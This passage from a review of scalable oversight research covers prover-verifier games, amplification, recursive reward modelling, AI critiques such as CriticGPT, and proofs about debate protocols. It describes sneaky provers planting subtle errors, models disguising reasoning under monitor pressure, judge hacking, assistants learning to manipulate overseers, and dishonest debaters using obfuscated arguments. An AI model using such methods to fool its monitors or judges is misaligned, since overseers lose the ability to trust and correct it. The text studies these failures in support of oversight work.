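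This conflict comes from using the monitor's verdicts as a training signal. Developers can avoid it by using the monitor only to detect cheating, but they must then correct the cheating some other way. They can also let the model reason freely and train only the explanation it writes afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues mention a similar separation as a way to reduce the legibility tax. The overseer may then learn little about the reasoning from the explanation, but training puts less direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning.

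### Changes that improve two properties at once

Designers have to choose between two conflicting properties only when a method is already about as good as it can be at both. Current methods are often well short of that, so designers can still improve both together.

The prover-verifier game is an example, despite its tax. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, contractors became better at judging its solutions, and the verifiers became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round, the provers needed more and more training to find a solution that fooled them. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no sneaky prover succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. The sneaky solutions that did succeed contained subtler errors, which people also seemed to find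 harder to spot, although the test with people had design flaws.

Splitting a check into parts can also help with more than one property. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two large tables of numbers. The person can redo the whole multiplication or run five quick random tests that each catch a wrong product at least half the time. Both take the same total effort, and the goal is to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones.

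| Way of checking | Wrong products accepted, at most | Correct products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Redoing the multiplication would be a perfect check for a computer, but a person is likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. The five tests are individually weaker but easier to carry out, and only they meet both goals. This result depends on how much harder Zhang and colleagues assumed the long calculation to be. If they halve that figure, redoing the multiplication also meets both goals and accepts more of the correct products. Splitting a task therefore helps only if each part is much easier than the whole.

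Adding a critic during training has also improved two properties together. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one copy of a model solved maths problems, another criticised its solutions, and a weaker judge assessed them. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. When the researchers weakened the judge, a further reply from the solver made up for much of the difference. Training with a critic took longer to reach its best accuracy, partly because about half of each batch trained the critic instead of the solver.

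## How well do amplification and recursive reward modelling do?

Amplification and recursive reward modelling both use the work of a person helped by AI assistants to train a more capable AI, which can become the next assistant. If every round leaves the assistants as trustworthy as before, people could eventually supervise tasks far beyond their own ability. Researchers have run the whole amplification process on small algorithmic puzzles, but on more realistic tasks they have mostly tested parts of it, such as whether people can split up a question and whether AI critiques help people find mistakes.

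### A round of amplification, step by step

Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$, the assistant $X$, and the second model, which learns to imitate the person, $H'$. $H'$ learns from records of $H$ working with $X$. At the same time, $H'$ and $X$ answer many more questions together, and $X$ learns from those answers through distillation.

One of their puzzles shows how ability builds up. It amounts to asking where a card ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 cards $k$ times, for any $k$ from 2 to 63. The expert can look up the effect of one shuffle and knows how to halve the problem. To follow a card through 12 shuffles, find where it is after 6, then follow the card in that position through 6 more. If $\sigma$ is the shuffle and $x$ the starting position, the rule is

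$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

At first $X$ answers at random, so the expert can handle only two or three shuffles, using look-ups. Once $X$ has learned those, the expert can ask it about half of a longer sequence, and together they can handle 4 to 7 shuffles. $X$ then learns those, and the process repeats for 8 to 15 shuffles, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63. By then $X$ answers in one step, perhaps by a method unlike the expert's halving. Apart from the look-ups, nobody has given it a correct answer.

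### Why trust should carry over from round to round

The argument for trusting the final AI resembles a proof by induction. If the current assistants' answers serve the person's aims, the combined answer does too, because the person combines them with those aims in mind. The next assistant learns to reproduce the combined answers and so inherits the aims. The base case is the first assistant, which learned from the person directly.

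If this works, the method has all three properties. It is faithful because each answer depends on the person's judgement about how to split a question and weigh the parts. It is robust because no assistant ever has a reason to mislead. It is scalable because the person's share of each question stays small, and $H'$ soon takes over most of that work. But the argument fails if amplification corrupts the person's aims or distillation loses them. For the assistants to keep improving, a person with several copies of $X$ must also do better than one copy alone.

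### Can amplification corrupt the person's aims?

The essay *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that trustworthiness depends on the task. A spam filter that is harmless when it can only sort messages may not be harmless once it can send them. Each round of amplification gives the assistants harder questions and more ways of answering them, so good behaviour on the old questions does not establish the good behaviour on new ones that the induction needs.

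An assistant given a small part of the job may also lack the context to do that part well. The essay's example is an AI that might run over a pigeon while driving someone to an important meeting. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the pigeon is one of thousands in the city or the last of its species. Developers could give every assistant the full context, but then they would lose the benefit of splitting the work. They could instead write out every trade-off in advance, but that would mean solving most of the original problem by hand.

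The person's own habits can cause trouble even if every assistant starts out honest. Suppose $H$ asks several copies of $X$ for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan $H$ likes. Distillation then trains the next assistant to produce plans that $H$ will like quickly. The essay predicts that a few rounds of this would produce assistants that are very good at manipulating $H$, who by then would rely on them to check for manipulation. Gozel's programming experiment gives this some support, since keeping the answers the judge liked best was enough to cause the problem there too.

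Good parts may also fail to make a good whole for a more general reason. Thousands of well-meaning people could run a computer program by hand, each following a simple rule about which symbol to pass on. Their good intentions would not affect what the program did, because none of them would understand it. Amplification therefore needs at least one participant who understands enough of the work to notice when it is going wrong.

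A commenter on the essay replies that Christiano is asking for something less demanding than correct values: each assistant only has to try to help the user and keep the user in control, a disposition called corrigibility. This may tolerate more error, because an AI with slightly wrong values might have a reason to resist correction, whereas an AI that is slightly bad at being corrigible would probably still accept it. The commenter also warns that this advantage may not be real, because corrigibility could be just as hard to learn. It also depends on $H$ being corrigible, so it would fail if the overseer pursued their own cause instead of the user's. Experiments with puzzles, book summaries and code reviews can't settle the dispute, because these tasks give an assistant no control to keep or hand back.

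### Can distillation lose them?

In the 2018 experiments, $X$ learned by copying answers. An exact copy would have the aims of the team it copied, but real copies contain errors, and you can't tell from an average error rate where they are. Suppose a new assistant agrees with the team on 99.9% of questions. The exceptions might be scattered slips, which voting can correct, or they might all be rare cases in which the team would have refused to help with something dangerous. In the second case, the assistant would have lost an important part of the team's aims.

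Christiano and colleagues suspected that many real applications would use rewards instead. The person and the assistants would judge answers, a reward model would learn their judgements, and $X$ would train to score well. That brings back the danger of judge hacking, since $X$ would be rewarded for exploiting any mistake the team makes. The team should judge better than the person alone, but it has to stay hard to fool as $X$ learns from its judgements.

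Small errors can also compound over the rounds, as the previous section's calculation showed. In the shuffle puzzle, they compounded only slightly. The expert and $X$ together were a little less accurate on each longer class of sequences than $X$ had been on the class before, because one long sequence needs several correct replies about shorter ones. The hard-coded expert also guarded against errors by returning a question mark instead of a guess when the replies to its sub-questions were contradictory or inconclusive, a defence that people often lack.

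### Work that nobody can split

Many people doubt that difficult intellectual work can be divided among assistants who each see a little of it. Christiano and colleagues reply that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of $X$ working together do only 10% better than one, the next assistant still has better work to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so they can also do tasks that can't run in parallel, and they have none of the rivalries that make human organisations hard to run.

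Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A person could ask assistants to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks. An assistant comparing costs could ask about construction, maintenance and disruption, and then look for similar projects elsewhere. Someone also has to decide how much present disruption is worth accepting for lower costs later. $X$ is supposed to learn such value judgements from how the person combines the answers.

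The 10% reply covers only the start of the loop. For the assistants to become arbitrarily capable, teamwork has to keep helping in every round. The doubt about HCH and calculus applies here too, since some ideas may take longer to learn than any one assistant has. Distillation might solve this, because the trained model doesn't have to split the question and could learn such ideas during training, but only experiments can show whether it would.

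### Five puzzles with a known solution

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on the shuffle puzzle and four others, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. $X$ learned all five. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question.

Amplification called on the expert between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed less expert input because showing how to split a question takes far fewer examples than showing how to solve every version of it. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, but thought the advantage would probably remain.

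However, the expert in these experiments was a short computer program that always split the question correctly. The results show that distillation can work without an answer key when the splitting is perfect. The experiments did not test whether people can split real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

### People who each see part of a problem

Ought (2018) tested this with people in place of AI assistants. Groups of seven to ten worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had 90 seconds to answer a small question or pass smaller ones to others. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The groups finished only a few questions in their one-hour sessions, although Ought thought they could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice.

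In a separate experiment, people took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes and then left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. The average puzzle got only about 70 minutes of work, and some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Some also made errors that carried over to later participants. Ought called all these experiments exploratory and concluded that splitting work up seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

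The following year Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had needed enormous trees of sub-questions, and that it made little sense to rebuild step by step what an expert could already do. An AI that can't copy people exactly also needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Ought had already described splitting up evaluation as effectively amplification, with reinforcement learning as the distillation step.

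In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a reviewer thought of a music album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a false one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, but the dishonest expert could lie in reply to those too, so a different judge decided each question in the same way. The experts could fake anything except quotations from the review.

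By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants did not discover good questioning strategies just by playing, and one careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win. The trees were still far too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the experts agree to argue about a single branch and concede the rest, which allowed games to finish but made the method more like debate.

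The 2020 film-review experiment described in the previous section used arguments of at most two levels. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When they also saw quotations for and against it, Ought could classify 65% of the claims correctly, and 69% when the argument also had sub-claims. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought chose the most favourable settings for each format afterwards, and its results don't show whether the extra level helped. Ought hoped that larger argument trees would work better when evidence is spread through a text. For example, it may be clear from two paragraphs of description, but not from any single sentence, that a film is avant-garde.

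These results are weak evidence against amplification. A tree that wears out 22 volunteers might take AI assistants a few minutes, so the method could succeed with AI even if no group of people demonstrated it. When Ought tried to automate the work in 2019, it had only GPT-2, a very early language model. A system built on GPT-2 answered about 30% of multi-step questions in a test set by splitting them and searching the web. The million-step Hanoi solution of 2025 shows that current models can go much further when someone supplies the right way to split the task. Ought's participants had to work out how to split their tasks themselves, and found it hard.

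### Summarising books one passage at a time

Some tasks can be split in an obvious, though crude, way. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut novels averaging over 100,000 words into short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, looking only at the short text the model had worked from. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level so it could follow the story.

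Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It is also a form of recursive reward modelling, because the lower summaries help people judge the higher ones. Each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if people had had to read the whole book first.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries also received these scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

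Some of the mistakes came from the splitting. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a proposal of marriage. A rater who compared the summary with the same passage might well have accepted it, and raters at the next level would have seen only the summary. Splitting also hides details that matter only later, such as clues in a mystery, and feelings that build up through hints too small for any chapter summary to mention. In such cases, each person can judge their own piece correctly and a reader of the book would still reject the final summary.

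Errors also built up from level to level. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Training on every level gave no clear improvement over training on only the first small group of passages and their combined summary, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible cause is that each model learned from summaries written by another model. Its own summaries differed slightly, so its input resembled its training data less as it moved up the tree. This kind of drift could undermine amplification over many rounds.

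A tree of summaries makes some errors easier to find, because a person can trace a surprising claim in a summary back to the original passage. That advantage would disappear after distillation. Wu and colleagues did not attempt distillation, which would have required a model that could take in a whole book at once. Their model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

Later work on weak supervisors has tested the training step without splitting the task. *EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several weak models in rounds on data easy enough for people to label, then combines their predictions one token at a time and trains a stronger model on the result. The stronger model improved on both familiar and new kinds of data. This is encouraging for distillation, though the method still depends on human labels at the start.

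### Do AI critiques help people evaluate?

In recursive reward modelling, a person judges the whole answer, and AI points out what they might miss. The method depends on this help being easier to check than the answer. For example, confirming a bug that someone points to is usually easier than finding it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this with summaries that covered one aspect of a text. They trained a single model to write and criticise summaries, so that the critic knew whatever the writer knew. Paid reviewers then listed the faults they found in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

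Reviewers with help found about 50% more faults. When people had written a summary with a deliberately hidden flaw, reviewers listed that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The extra criticisms were nearly as sound as the others, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of criticisms valid with help and 73% without. Help also made reviewers stricter. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one fault 78% of the time instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

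Even with help, reviewers missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it. They also saved no time, partly because the task took only about ten minutes. The model's critiques were less helpful than critiques written by people. Saunders and colleagues suggested training a model on the assisted evaluations and then training critics to criticise other critics. They left both steps to later work.

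An assistant also has to keep up as the AI it criticises gets better. Saunders and colleagues compared models of five sizes. People could find no fault with over 30% of the summaries from the best models, compared with under 15% from the weakest. But as the models got larger, their ability to criticise their own summaries grew faster than the difficulty of finding faults in them. This is good news for scalability, although the trend was less clear on simpler artificial tasks. Saunders and colleagues also didn't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which would reward the model for hiding faults in its summaries.

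### What a model can detect but not explain

A critic is useful only if it can put a fault into words. To see how much gets lost, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The model could pick the answer it considered less likely to contain a flaw, without giving a reason. Or it could criticise both answers, and people would decide which had the more serious valid criticism against it. The gap is

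$$\text{quality of the answer chosen by detection} - \text{quality of the answer chosen by critique}$$

If the gap is positive, the model can detect a flaw more often than it can convince a person of it. For summaries, the gap was positive and did not shrink in larger models. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading questions, where the critiques were more reliable than the model's own judgements.

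A positive gap doesn't prove that a model detected a specific flaw that it didn't report. For example, it might recognise the style of a reviewer whose summaries tend to be poor and rate the answer lower without finding a flaw. People may also reject a good critique. Still, an overseer who relies on critiques learns only about flaws the model can express. This limits the verdict's faithfulness, because a person with full information might object to something that no critique mentions.

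### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on work from its own training process. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

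CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think they caught fewer bugs mainly because their reviews were short, and then because they lacked some specialist knowledge. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks other than coding.

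Its weakness was that it also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their system generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

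Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 2.0 and criticises one passage, while another has a rating of 1.4 and criticises five. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are 2.1 and 1.9, so the system picks the short critique. With $\lambda = 0.2$ they are 2.2 and 2.4, so it picks the long one. Every setting trades missed bugs against false alarms, and the right choice depends on which is worse.

How much false alarms matter also depends on how common real bugs are. The main tests used code with known bugs, which makes a critic look more useful than it would be on code that is mostly sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug. If a critic catches 90% of these and invents a serious bug in 10% of the others, it raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. About a third of its warnings are right, and that share falls as the AI that writes the code improves.

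A person can filter out some of the false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. With its help, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, invented fewer, and wrote more thorough reviews than people working without help. In the example above, a reviewer who dismissed two thirds of the false alarms and kept every true one would raise the share of correct warnings to almost 60%.

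That works only while people can tell real bugs from invented ones. The training had the same limit, because contractors can insert only bugs they understand. When McAleese and colleagues included code without inserted bugs, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were worse. An AI that writes code its reviewers don't understand could make kinds of mistakes that nobody would have thought to insert.

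### How the two methods compare

Amplification has better evidence of reducing human effort than recursive reward modelling does. It greatly reduced the expert's work on the puzzles and the reading required for book summaries, but in both cases the researchers already knew how to split the task. Ought's participants did not, and splitting made their work much slower. Recursive reward modelling has mostly improved what people find in the same amount of time. The book experiment is the best evidence that it saves effort through several levels of help, but the quality fell over those levels. No experiment has yet shown that either method scales to work nobody can evaluate unaided.

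Recursive reward modelling, in its usual form, is probably more faithful than amplification, because a person still considers the whole answer and can reject a critique that misses the point. Its verdicts leave out whatever the assistants can't explain. Amplification loses more, because meaning that depends on the whole text can disappear before anyone can notice. It may do better on questions such as the cost of a transport scheme, where the parts are largely separate and people know how they fit together.

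Amplification and recursive reward modelling are both weakest on robustness. Amplification can accumulate errors even when every participant is honest, and Ought could not reliably protect its judges from a single dishonest expert. Human reviewers with AI critiques still missed most of the flaws that people had deliberately hidden, and neither critique study trained an AI to get its answers past the assisted reviewers. The 2026 maths experiment with a critic did train an AI this way, and its judge stayed reliable for longer. But the judge was another AI and the problems had known answers, so it is uncertain whether critiques would protect a human judge in the same way.

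## What has been proved about debate and related protocols?

Because tests can't cover every strategy an AI might use, theorists have also looked for proofs. They have shown that a judge can settle very large questions by watching a debate and answering a few small ones. Since 2018, their assumptions about the debaters' computing power have become more realistic, but their assumptions about people are still crude.

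### Human judgement as an oracle

A proof needs a mathematical stand-in for the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use an oracle, which is a function that takes a short question and returns yes or no:

$$\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^l \to \{0,1\}$$

Here $l$ is the length of the question in bits. Anyone can put questions to the oracle, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. In the company records example, a question might be "Was this licence valid on 3 March?", with a copy of the licence attached. Deciding whether the company broke the waste law then takes a longer procedure that combines the oracle's answers to many such questions. In the theorems, a verdict is correct if it matches what the full procedure would give.

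The debaters use the oracle too, because an AI model can predict how a person would answer. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so limiting them limits the human work per debate. After training, developers would run the debate without people and accept the first AI's answer unless its opponent objected.

Much of the older theory of interactive proofs, which have a single prover, fails when some steps are questions to an oracle, because its main theorems require a complete mathematical description of every step. Adding a second prover who argues against the first restores much of what interactive proofs could do without oracles, which is the theoretical case for debate.

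An oracle is simpler than a person because its answers don't depend on who asks or what came before, whereas the people who judged AI debates about detective stories were swayed by which debater spoke first. Some of the theorems allow the oracle's answers to vary at random, but none of the debate theorems covers a judge who is consistently wrong about one kind of question.

### Debaters with unlimited power

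A judge working alone can check an answer that comes with a short, complete justification, such as a filled-in sudoku. Problems of this kind form the class NP. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who watches a perfectly played debate can handle a class thought to be much larger, called PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer takes. ("Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

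Such a computation can be far too long to write down. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory can pass through $2^{1000}$ states, a number with 302 digits. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the computation ends in "yes", and the other, Bob, disagrees. Alice states what the memory holds at the halfway point. If "yes" is wrong, at least one half of the computation doesn't lead from its stated beginning to its stated end, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the half he picked, so each round halves the stretch in dispute. After 1,000 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If Alice told the truth throughout, every stretch Bob could pick is correct and she wins.

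The last step may be a question to the oracle, so the argument still works when the computation depends on human judgement. The judge has to answer that one question correctly and doesn't need to understand the rest of the computation.

However, the debaters need impossible abilities. Alice must know the exact contents of the memory after $2^{999}$ steps, and Bob must know which half contains the error. The theorem therefore shows what debate could achieve in principle, but gives little evidence about debates between real AI models.

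### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem puts only a loose upper limit on the judge's work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge must read and find that very few are enough.

They consider a question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number and looks up three bits, namely the gate's output and its two inputs. Since a number that picks out one of $s$ gates takes $\log_2 s$ bits, the judge reads at most

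$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits. For a circuit with $2^{30}$ gates, which is more than a billion, that makes 33. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have misstated at least one gate, because the input fixes the correct value of every gate in turn. Here the debaters don't need unlimited power. Each of them only has to work through the circuit.

The same device reduces how much the judge reads in the PSPACE debate. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer can depend on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Choosing the bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three.

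They conclude that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit input, however hard the problem, but that figure is the lower limit. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's original calculation. If that took $n^2$ gates, the judge would read up to 43 bits, still a tiny fraction of the input.

But bits are a poor measure of human effort. Checking an AND gate takes no thought, while checking whether one sentence of a legal analysis follows from two others may take an expert. The result also requires everyone to agree beforehand on a circuit that answers the question, and nobody has such a circuit for deciding whether a company broke the law. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the count.

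### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the PSPACE debate, Bob always knows which half is wrong. In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described what happens when he can't find out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates her point with prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and no published method could find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Nine of these statements are true. Bob has to pick the false one, and he can only guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones. After 300 rounds a single number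 is left, and the chance that Bob has guessed right every time is 1 in $10^{300}$.

This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. The judge can't just take Bob's word that there is a flaw, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but the example stands for questions that only the AIs can answer. Such arguments also arose spontaneously in earlier debate experiments. Amplification can have the same problem, because it also relies on answers to sub-questions that may be harder than the original question.

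### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by not splitting questions. Alice has to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't use the trick with the ranges, because she would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor.

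The name means that both the debaters and the judge can be efficient. If the full argument has $T$ steps, the debaters need computing time of about $T \log T$, and the judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however large $T$ is. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Bob only has to go through the steps and predict what a person would say about each, which doesn't require solving anything hard.

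People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to an oracle whose answers vary at random. Holland and colleagues analysed this version, debate with cross-examination, in which Alice states a probability for each step. For example, in a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice might exclude a study for a clear flaw in its methods and estimate that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, she wins only if the share of human raters who agree is close to her estimate.

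Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that the final verdict not be too sensitive to them. If every answer's probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the verdict must change by at most $K\delta$, for some number $K$. The number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to $K^2$. For a verdict that depends on 100 judgements all being right, $K$ is 100 and $K^2$ is 10,000, so a person would do better to check all 100 directly. The protocol saves work only if $K$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$.

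Even when $K$ is 1, the fixed number of questions is not small. The protocol as published has the judge collect

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

answers to the disputed question, in order to tell whether Alice's estimate is right to within 1 part in 600. A tighter proof would presumably reduce this number. The theorem only promises that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In return, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time and a dishonest one at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens the gap. A version of the proof with slightly different constants has passed a computer check.

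The protocol assumes that the AI models can predict human judgements very accurately, and that those judgements vary only at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle answers some questions wrongly. The protocol also requires the AI to write everything out, so an AI that wrote a large program would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some correct answers may have no justification of manageable length that a person could follow.

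### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, goes back to splitting questions. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, instead of saying which part is false. Alice then picks one part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

In the prime number example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely, which fits his earlier statement that the number isn't prime. He therefore gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. When Alice picks one and divides it into ten smaller ranges, Bob spreads the remaining 10% over them, at 1% each. His estimates are slightly off every time, but Alice can't exploit the errors because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

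The scoring works as follows. Let $p$ be Bob's earlier estimate for the claim now in dispute. Alice chooses $a = 1$ if she thinks it too low, $a = -1$ if she thinks it too high and $a = 0$ if she thinks it about right. Bob gives new estimates for the parts of that claim, and the protocol draws a set of answers at random from them. Let $z$ be 1 if these answers make the claim true and 0 otherwise. Alice's reward, which Bob pays, is

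$$\rho^{-k}\, a\,(z - p)$$

where $k$ is the number of rounds still to come. In the last round, $z$ is the human's answer. Alice therefore gains whenever she correctly predicts which way Bob's later estimates, or the human, will depart from his earlier ones. She also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. If Bob is wrong about a true claim, he must at some point contradict either himself or the human. The rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so what an honest Alice wins at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

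The number $\rho$ measures how stable an argument is. Suppose each part of the argument has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion then has at most a chance $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. Alice's argument about the ten ranges is not very stable, because a single wrong part overturns it. An honest Alice defending a real prime would also lose with this argument, but she could use a more stable one, such as the results of many quick tests, none of which matters much alone. The protocol rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, since they see no way for the protocol to tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

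The original preprint contained an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. The version of July 2026 corrects the error, but the new result holds only on average over a set of questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular one. Bob's winning strategy can also depend on Alice's, which makes it harder to learn through training. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on the computing power he needs contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten parts and impractically large for a hundred.

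The guarantee also depends heavily on the human answer in the last round. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of only 1/256, while the reward in the last round alone can be as high as 1, so a judge who wrongly favoured Bob in that round 0.4% of the time could cancel her advantage.

### Rejecting arguments that depend on too little

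*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same kinds of arguments more simply. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random and the debate continues on it. At the last step, a person answers one small question, and Alice loses if the answer contradicts hers.

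Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some finding, and says that 66 of them do. If fewer than half do, at most 49 papers support the finding, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about a quarter, of finding a false report if he checks one of the 66 at random.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the finding, a single false report could make her conclusion wrong, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

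| | Alice reports 66 of 99 | Alice reports 50 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| False reports needed to hide a false conclusion | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds one | At least 26% | At least 2% |
| Sensitivity | 3.9 | 50 |
| Result if the limit is 4 | The debate continues | Alice loses |

Sensitivity has a general definition that covers any rule for combining the parts. Give each part $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that every set of parts whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

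$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i$$

With 66 reported supporters, each gets a weight of 1/17, so the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the parts that Alice misreported have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

When Bob picks a misreported part, Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. After $d$ levels, the chance of catching her is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. A single debate is therefore weak evidence, but each new debate gives Bob another chance. About 293 debates catch a false claim with 99% probability, since

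$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{293} \approx 0.99$$

The person answers one question per debate, so 293 in all. If each claim has 99 parts, the full argument ends in $99^3 = 970{,}299$ questions. The person therefore answers far fewer questions than the full argument contains, but the number of debates needed still rises steeply with depth. At ten levels, the same confidence would take nearly five million debates.

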